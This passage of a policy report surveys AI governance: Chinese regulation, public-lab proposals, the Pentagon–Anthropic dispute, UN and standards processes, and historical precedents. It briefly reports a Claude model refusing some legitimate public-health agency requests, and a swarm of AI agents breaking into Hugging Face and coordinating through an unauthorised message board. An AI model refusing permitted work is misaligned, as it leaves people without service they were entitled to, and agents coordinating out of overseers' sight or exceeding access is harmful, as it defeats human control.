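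Chinese institutions have begun to work on those risks, though mostly without binding law. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that the main standards committee has set up a working group on AI safety, and that a state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its benchmark. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the regulator prefers to update such guidance rather than issue new binding rules.

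China may now move faster on AI legislation. Its cabinet, the State Council, put comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for 2026, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*. The cabinet had also listed a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, promised to speed up a "foundational and comprehensive" law and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards could cover training and internal use, but Wang gave no thresholds or date. Caixin also notes that China still has no national law dedicated to AI.

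China therefore has the kind of compulsory check before release that the United States lacks, but it covers other dangers. Both countries are short of expertise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that the bodies with authority over AI lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models.

### Proposals for public laboratories

Some people want public bodies to build frontier models themselves. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. A more common proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly. It would work alongside companies and share its results.

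In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI that matches or surpasses people at every mental task. Despite the name, the plan relied on long-term government contracts with private companies, which would still have owned the models.

Public institutions have built general models, but smaller ones. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a private model released ten months later, has 40 times as many.

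Much of the difference is money. CERN spends roughly $1.5 billion a year, while Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 came to that much about every eight days. Supporters of public development can reply that governments pay for what they consider essential, and that a year at that rate would be about $70 billion, less than a tenth of American defence spending. It would still be difficult to persuade a legislature to spend that much on a laboratory that might fall behind.

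Keeping the staff is harder, because buying a company does not oblige them to stay. Civil service pay limits would drive many of them away, but a public laboratory could avoid those limits. The US government owns Los Alamos National Laboratory but pays a contractor to run it, so the staff are not on federal pay scales. Even so, a contractor running an AI laboratory could not easily match the stock that AI companies offer.

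Unlike CERN, which publishes its results, a jointly run frontier AI laboratory would have to protect its model weights while giving every member state enough access to trust the others. The Manhattan Project was partly a joint effort, and Klaus Fuchs, who passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, joined it with the British team. Tighter secrecy would reduce the risk of such leaks but would also keep out journalists and independent researchers. A public laboratory that tests companies' models and studies their safety would be much cheaper because it would not have to train its own frontier model.

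### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Public control carries a risk too, because officials may use it to gain power over citizens or punish critics. The argument over control became an actual dispute in 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who decides what a military AI model may do.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited uses including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible.

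A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, said the department did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected instead to a supplier having the final say. Joel Thayer (2026), defending the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

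On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it or declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal notice in early March was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it plainly applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts.

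Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | San Francisco district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic asks for review |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the measures | |
| 2 April | The government appeals against Lin's order | |
| 8 April | | Judges refuse to suspend the designation |
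| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | Judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had not first given it a proper chance to respond. She thought the claimed fear of sabotage was implausible, because Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security and his department kept negotiating with it afterwards. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions and could not see how the military used Claude. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

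The Washington judges gave the government's judgment more weight. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. That worry has some basis even without sabotage. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, though Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The risk of refusals is a reason to test a model or buy a different one, but it does not explain why contractors should have had to stop using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

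The upheld designation still bars Anthropic from the military contracts it covers, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the Washington case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because since 2018 that court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

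Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, warned that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The same pressure could undermine safety regulation. If an official can both license models and buy them for the military, a developer may fear losing a licence if it refuses a contract. Separate agencies for licensing and buying, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, and Lin's ruling is evidence that courts can provide a real check.

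A private contract is not a good permanent place for limits on surveillance and weapons. Anthropic could abandon its restrictions under commercial pressure, and voters did not choose its executives. Congress could write such limits into law. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns, but a law would bind the department whichever supplier it used.

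## The international processes under way

Congress can bind American companies, but no legislature can write a rule for both the United States and China. A rule covering both requires an agreement between states or a common practice that both countries choose to adopt. Many governments want one or the other. Speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The table lists the main routes to a global rule.

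| Route | Who takes part | The most it can produce | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Reports on the evidence | Work feeds into the May 2027 Dialogue |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and civil society | A summary by its co-chairs | May 2027, New York |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them with a veto | An order that binds every state | None announced |
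| Singapore's framework convention | All UN members, if talks begin | A treaty, with stricter protocols later | None announced |
| Finnish and Norwegian call | 20 countries and the European Commission | Political pressure | Still open for endorsement |
| G20 | The largest economies, including the US and China | A joint declaration | British presidency, 2027 |
| ISO/IEC standards | National standards institutes | Voluntary standards | Continuous work |
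| European standards | National institutes of 34 countries | Standards with legal weight under the AI Act | Target of late 2026 for the main ones |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Founded by nine countries and the EU | Shared testing methods | Periodic joint exercises |
| Council of Europe convention | European and other states that ratify it | Treaty duties for those states | Depends on ratifications |
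| China's world AI organisation | 37 states | Shared standards and cooperation | Leadership still to be settled |

### The UN's panel and its dialogue

The General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members from different regions and disciplines, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a speech summarised in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). The Assembly asked the panel for reports that inform policy but do not prescribe it.

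The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its central finding, according to *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), is that the abilities of AI systems have advanced faster than the research lawmakers would need to write good rules. This gives governments a reason to hurry, but treaty negotiators who wanted to name specific tests would have little settled science to draw on. The panel can work faster than a treaty conference. By September it had issued a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face, describing how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The brief gave governments without their own evaluators an account that did not come from OpenAI.

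The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting with a mandate to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Participants did not negotiate a text. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary that lists four areas of "emerging convergence". Two of them, described in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, are points almost any government could accept, namely that AI holds promise for development and that countries have very unequal access to computing power, data and skills.

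Neither body is likely to gain more power soon. Oweke, the former Kenyan adviser who helped secure their creation, told Stokel-Walker that member states can review them only in 2027 or 2028. He also complained that AI companies call on governments to act together but have "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" at the UN's discussions. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want a smaller change before the May session. They propose a formal channel to bring the panel's evidence to the negotiators, who currently work separately from the scientists.

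### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

The Security Council is the only UN body that can order every member state to act. In 2004, for example, it required all states to pass laws against helping terrorists obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every state to make developers test models before deployment. But any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution.

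France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and convened its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The meeting was a briefing, with no resolution to vote on. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes in detail what the invited speakers wanted.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and secure channels for warning governments and infrastructure operators about new threats. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe. Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support,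 such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to verify that states keep their commitments and for common tests for misuse and loss of control.

Amodei's common tests come closest to a pre-deployment rule because they would give governments something definite to require. But in Xinhua's account, none of the three asked for an international body that could stop a release. Altman did tell the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

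The United States has rejected new global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). A year earlier, he told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised international control, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes an alternative American policy of setting standards in practice by exporting American technology. A country that builds its services on American chips and models would follow American practice without signing an agreement, but it would have no say in that practice, which currently includes no compulsory federal test before release.

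China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming a "clique" in technology and forcing other countries to take sides. He wanted governments to promote open-source models, which is also the approach of most leading Chinese developers. China has generally supported a UN role more than the United States has, but a rule limiting the publication of model weights would hurt Chinese companies most. Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting.

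Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a single set of global standards. G20 declarations are not binding, however, and they normally need every member's consent, so the American objection would be an obstacle there too. Washington and Beijing have also been talking directly about AI incidents.

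### Three calls for a new framework

Two days before the Council met, Finland and Norway published the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
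2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The Finnish president's office lists the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries: Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India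 had not signed.

The signatories are asking for less than the title suggests. They want mandatory testing, but they address that demand to companies and name no authority to compel them. The proposed institution would convene governments only after a model had crossed a threshold, and the leaders ask UN members only to "explore" creating it. Still, an unusually broad group of governments has endorsed independent testing before deployment, and many of them could require it for models sold in their markets.

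Singapore went further towards a treaty. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that countries should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols, as the UN's climate convention did. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan called for rigorous testing before deployment and clear limits on what autonomous systems may do. He also suggested an institution with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He thought it was too late to ask for a halt because of great-power rivalry and the money at stake. The Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked for a common legal framework.

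Singapore offered an idea to explore rather than a draft. To start negotiations on it, a group of states would normally put a resolution to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. If the United States voted against the resolution and lost, the talks would go ahead without one of the two countries that matter most.

On 23 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres then urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

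A year is very short for a treaty. The General Assembly decided in December 2019 to negotiate a cybercrime convention and adopted the text in December 2024, and ratification comes after that. Governments could agree on a political declaration by November 2027, but it would bind companies no more than the Paris Call, a set of promises that six countries and ten companies signed in November. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so he won't be in office to press them.

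### How technical standards are written

If a treaty required testing, the obvious bodies to specify the tests would be the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They share a subcommittee on AI, SC 42, in which each participating country, including the United States and China, has one vote.

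A standard begins when a member proposes it and enough others agree to supply experts. A working group writes a draft, the national institutes send comments, and the group revises it, often more than once. The draft then goes to a 12-week ballot. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. ISO says the process usually takes about three years.

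At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 216 while the committee was writing one standard. Committees cope with this by standardising things that change slowly. The best-known result is ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard published in December 2023, which covers matters such as assigning responsibilities and keeping records of risk assessments. Anthropic obtained a certificate under it in January 2025. The certificate shows that an auditor found the company's procedures in order, not that a particular model is safe to release.

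European standards carry more legal weight. A joint committee of two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards for the AI Act. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the duties it covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline, and CEN and CENELEC later shortened their procedures, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. In November 2025, partly because the standards were not ready, the Commission proposed postponing the legal duties, which concern "high-risk" uses such as hiring. For frontier models, the Commission relied on a code of practice that independent experts drafted in less than a year.

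The experts on these committees are usually volunteers whose employers pay for their time, so large companies can afford to send more of them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 experts on the European committee in January 2025 and reported that more than half worked for companies or consultancies. Some of this is unavoidable because so much of the expertise is inside the companies, but an expert from a developer has an obvious reason to prefer a standard that requires paperwork to one that sets a threshold systems must meet.

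Government evaluators could supply what the committees lack. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes. China was not among the founders. At the launch the members agreed that a good risk assessment should, among other things, be transparent, comprehensive and reproducible. They have since tested models together. One exercise in 2025 gave AI agents tasks involving leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, to improve the test methods rather than to pass or fail the models. The institutes have not agreed on a score above which a developer must hold a model back. In late 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name, and it now describes its subject as measurement, evaluation and science.

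### The Council of Europe's treaty and China's organisation

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a treaty opened for signature in September 2024, already mentions testing before use. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. States outside Europe can join the convention, and JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) quotes the Council's secretary general on its "potentially global reach". Britain, the European Union and, under President Biden, the United States have signed it.

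The Council of Europe's convention on AI requires each party to have measures to identify and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these should include a requirement to test a system before its first use and again after significant changes. A government could use this provision as a legal basis for requiring tests before release.

It could also avoid the duty quite easily. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state declares whether it will apply the same obligations or deal with the risks by "other appropriate measures". The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use, and the research exemption would cover much internal deployment. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three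 of them by Council of Europe members. Given what Kratsios told the Security Council, American ratification looks very unlikely under the present administration. China took no part in the negotiations.

China proposed its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and most of the others were African or Asian, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more countries joined soon afterwards, while the organisation was still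 settling its leadership and governance.

WAICO's stated aims are to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that becoming the world's norm-setter for AI would be "no small feat". WAICO could compete with ISO and the Western institutes if its members adopted Chinese standards as a group. But so far it has few means of setting norms for frontier models, because only one member is home to any leading developers.

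Countries can join the organization without taking China's side in everything. Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* names South Africa among the founders. South Africa also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, as did Kazakhstan.

### Objections from countries without frontier developers

Countries with little say over AI have reasons to support any forum that gives them a seat. Guterres told a summit in New Delhi in February that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" (UN India, 2026). Several existing processes are open to that criticism. European governments and their partners drafted the Council of Europe's treaty, and China initiated and hosts WAICO. ISO gives every participating country an equal vote, but a vote is worth less to a country that cannot pay experts to attend three years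 of meetings. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay suggest a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, to bring poorer countries into the UN's talks. Such a fund would cost little by the AI industry's standards.

The other complaint is that rich countries ask others to take on safety duties without offering them a share of the benefits. At the Barbados summit, the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of specialised chips to give each country a basic level of computing power. The summit's final statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Many delegations in Geneva had made the same point, and the co-chairs recorded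 that access to other people's models is not enough.

The strength of this objection depends on the rule. Ghana would lose very little if a developer in San Francisco had to test a model for its ability to help make a pathogen, and Ghanaians would be safer. Ghana would lose more from a limit on publishing weights. A university in Accra can run an open-weight model on its own machines and adapt it to local languages, whereas a foreign company or government can cut off a subscription, as the US government did in June. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made a related argument when he told the Security Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few countries and everyone else. Negotiators who want to restrict open weights will probably have to offer something in return, such as guaranteed access or computing power.

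### Which routes could bind a developer before deployment

The Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue, the G20 and the Finnish and Norwegian call can settle facts and definitions and build support for a binding text that others would write, but they cannot impose a duty on any developer.

A UN convention could oblige states to forbid deployment of a model until it has passed agreed tests. If countries follow Singapore's suggestion, the convention would probably contain only principles, and the duty would come in a later protocol that each state would have to put into its own law. The Security Council could impose the same duty much faster, since its resolutions need no ratification, but the United States would almost certainly veto one at present. The Council of Europe's convention can support such a duty in countries that ratify it and choose to apply it to companies. WAICO's members would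 have to agree to go well beyond its published functions to create such a duty.

Standards bodies and the network of institutes cannot compel anyone either, but they can write a test that a national law then makes compulsory. This route would be the easiest for the United States and China to accept, because both vote in SC 42 and each could write the same standard into its own rules without signing a treaty or accepting an international inspector. China already makes developers assess chatbots against a domestic standard before offering them to the public, so it would mainly have to add new risks to that assessment. The United States would first have to pass a law requiring testing. At ISO's usual pace, a standard proposed in January 2027 would be ready around the start of 2030.

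## What earlier technologies show about the timing of global rules

A technical standard that took three years would be quick compared with most binding rules that governments have agreed for earlier technologies. The table covers nuclear energy, aviation, ozone-depleting chemicals, bank lending and recombinant DNA (genes spliced together from different organisms). For each field, it gives the time from the first formal proposal of common rules until some version of them bound anyone.

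For comparison, one AI developer, Anthropic, released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, 350 days later. It released at least three other leading Claude models in between (Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5), so the average gap between releases was at most 88 days.

| Rule | First formal proposal | In force | Time taken | Claude releases in that time, at one every 88 days | National rule already in place |
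|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (nuclear weapons) | June 1946 | March 1970 | 23 years 9 months | 98 | US state monopoly, 1946 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months | 15 | US licences for private reactors, 1954 |
| Paris convention (aviation) | May 1910 | July 1922 | 12 years 2 months | 50 | British power to close airspace, 1911 |
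| Chicago convention (aviation) | November 1944 | April 1947 | 2 years 5 months | 10 | US licences for pilots and aircraft, 1927 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | May 1981 | January 1989 | 7 years 7 months | 32 | US aerosol ban, 1978 |
| Basel Accord (bank capital) | 1984 | End of 1992 | 8 to 9 years | 33 to 37 | Swiss minimum ratios, 1935 |
| US guidelines (recombinant DNA) | July 1974 | June 1976 | 1 year 11 months | 8 | None |

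Counting releases somewhat overstates the gap, because some releases are modest updates and a rule that came into force late would still cover every later model. The starting dates are also debatable. The Paris convention took three years and four months if we count from its drafting in March 1919 instead of the failed conference of 1910.

### Nuclear energy: a global plan that failed

In 1946 the United States proposed global rules for nuclear energy before a nuclear industry existed. The Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), mainly the work of a board of consultants, called itself "a place to begin". It proposed an international authority that would own the dangerous parts of the technology and do research. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants argued that a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise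 a new threat.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, added that no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and inspections afterwards. It would not accept the plan, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

In August 1946, without waiting for the negotiations, Congress barred private commercial use of atomic energy and created what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls a "virtual Government monopoly". In 1954 it reversed the ban and let companies own reactors under licence, though the government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel for another ten years. A single agency had to both promote the industry and regulate its safety, which the commission's own account, *Our History*, describes as a difficult goal.

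The United States was the only nuclear power in 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented its plan for international control of atomic energy. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and it began work in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect in March 1970. By then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested weapons, and the treaty recognized them as nuclear powers.

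Baruch's proposal failed because one government already had the weapon, the other was trying to build it, and neither trusted the other to go first, not because it came too early. Washington and Beijing could reach the same deadlock over AI. The American monopoly kept private firms out for eight years, but only because the government already owned the plants and the secrets, whereas companies own both in frontier AI.

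### Aviation: a treaty that governments copied before it was in force

Of earlier technologies, aviation came closest to having global rules when the industry began. In 1908 at least ten German balloons reportedly landed in France, carrying mostly army officers. France called a conference, and in May 1910 nineteen European states met in Paris. They drafted 55 articles, including provisions for airworthiness certificates, but could not agree on whether foreign aircraft should have the same rights as a country's own. According to *The Paris Convention of 1910*, a history from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, the talks broke down for political reasons and countries fell back on bilateral agreements.

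After the First World War, a new commission reused much of the 1910 draft and finished in seven months. On 13 October 1919, 27 states signed the Paris Convention. The first international commercial flight, between Paris and London, took place the same year. The convention put its technical rules in annexes that a permanent commission could amend. ICAO's *The 1919 Paris Convention* notes that these annexes had the same force as the treaty itself. This arrangement addressed an objection that people now raise against an AI treaty, that governments would have to renegotiate it whenever the technology changed.

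The 1919 Paris air convention did not take effect until July 1922, but countries could use its text before then. *Walking the Line* (Seyer, 2015) shows that the air regulations Canada approved in December 1919 copied the convention's rules for flying almost word for word. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, because it was tied to the League of Nations. American pilots still had to follow its terms to fly into Canada.

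Article 5 of the convention required members to close their airspace to aircraft from countries outside it. Canada ratified only with a reservation, because it could not police nearly 4,000 miles of border and did not want to lose the United States, its main aviation partner. It then kept renewing a "temporary" courtesy for American pilots until 1929. A country can use access to its territory to make foreign owners follow a rule, but it will hesitate to exclude an outsider it depends on.

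The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a short history of the first federal regulator, says that people with commercial interests in flying eventually pressed the US government for safety standards, and Congress passed a law in May 1926. The system of national certificates that now governs airliners grew from that law. Most countries with airlines already had regulators by 1944, when 52 states signed the Chicago convention that replaced the Paris one. The Soviet Union did not join until 1970.

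### Ozone: how DuPont came round

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. The UN's environment programme decided in 1981 to work towards a treaty, and governments adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985. It committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFC use. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998.

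DuPont had about a quarter of the world market for CFCs. Dialogue Earth reports that the company identified the leading alternative in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Yet according to Smith (1998), DuPont led the industry's opposition to further controls until 1986, then lobbied for a quick and binding international agreement.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute Du Pont's shift to supporting international limits on CFCs mainly to profit. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international rule would create a market for more expensive substitutes that few companies could make. They also cite the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica and the threat of new American rules. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that no immediate crisis "demands unilateral regulation". Greenpeace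 presents this as evidence of obstruction, but the company was probably objecting mainly to the United States regulating alone, since a company that expects national rules has good reason to want its foreign competitors under the same ones.

Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, accepts that governments pushed firms to innovate but thinks the usual account neglects the power firms had from controlling the technology. On either account, negotiators needed DuPont's knowledge of what could replace CFCs and how soon.

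The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so that producers would gain little by relocating, as the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains. In 1990 governments tightened the target to a complete phase-out by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries comply. The early, partial rule turned out to be a step towards a strict one, though nobody could have counted on that in 1985.

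### Bank capital: two governments go first

A bank's capital is roughly its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Higher capital makes a bank safer but usually less profitable, so each government is tempted to require less of its own banks. Lichtenstein (1988), in *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence*, quotes the banking scholar Richard Dale, who called this "an inbuilt tendency towards competitive deregulation". AI developers warn of a very similar pressure when they say that rules at home would let China take the lead.

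In 1984 Paul Volcker, the head of the US central bank, proposed a common minimum capital ratio of 5% to his foreign counterparts, who rejected it, according to Amrein's *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (2024). American regulators then published a national proposal, and their banks complained that it would not apply to foreign rivals. After three months of talks, the US and British authorities announced a joint scheme on 8 January 1987. In *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), the Bank of England said that international banks had been asking for convergence and that it hoped Japan and others would follow.

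Japan joined later that year. The Basel Committee of bank supervisors had been working on capital rules since 1984, and it agreed on a common framework in December 1987, when the main financial centres had already committed. The final version, the Basel Accord of July 1988, required capital of 8% by the end of 1992, so a bank with $100 million of ordinary company loans needed $8 million. National supervisors imposed the Accord, since it was not a treaty and did not bind banks directly. The Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee* says that virtually every country with internationally active banks adopted it.

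Oatley and Nabors (1998) dispute that the Basel rules on bank capital benefited the world as a whole. In *Redistributive Cooperation*, they argue that American politicians wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and that agreement came only after the United States used its financial power to rule out the status quo. The concern for safety was also real, since banks had failed and international lending was in trouble. Chinese officials could easily see an American testing standard for AI as Oatley and Nabors see Basel, as a cost aimed at a competitor.

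Basel also shows that an agreed rule can later weaken. In 1996 the committee let banks use their own models to calculate part of the capital they had to hold. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, it found a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks measured their risks, and it finished tightening the rules in 2017. A standard that lets AI developers choose how to measure danger could go wrong in the same way.

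### Recombinant DNA: quick rules for some laboratories

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until somebody had assessed the risks. Scientists generally complied. In February 1975, at the Asilomar conference centre in California, researchers from several countries agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into detailed guidelines that it issued and put into effect on 23 June 1976.

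Of the five cases, this was the fastest, and the only one in which people acted before anyone had shown that the danger existed. It was fast because NIH controlled research funding. NIH (1976) applied the guidelines to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and could withhold funds from anyone who ignored them. It expected other laboratories to follow. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the other federal agencies later agreed to require compliance in the work they funded.

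Private firms did not have to follow the guidelines. Genentech, the first well-known genetic engineering company, was founded the year they were issued. In 1977 a federal committee recommended a law covering private research, but Congress never passed one, so compliance remained voluntary. Britain showed that a national law could close this gap when its 1978 regulations required private laboratories to notify the authorities too.

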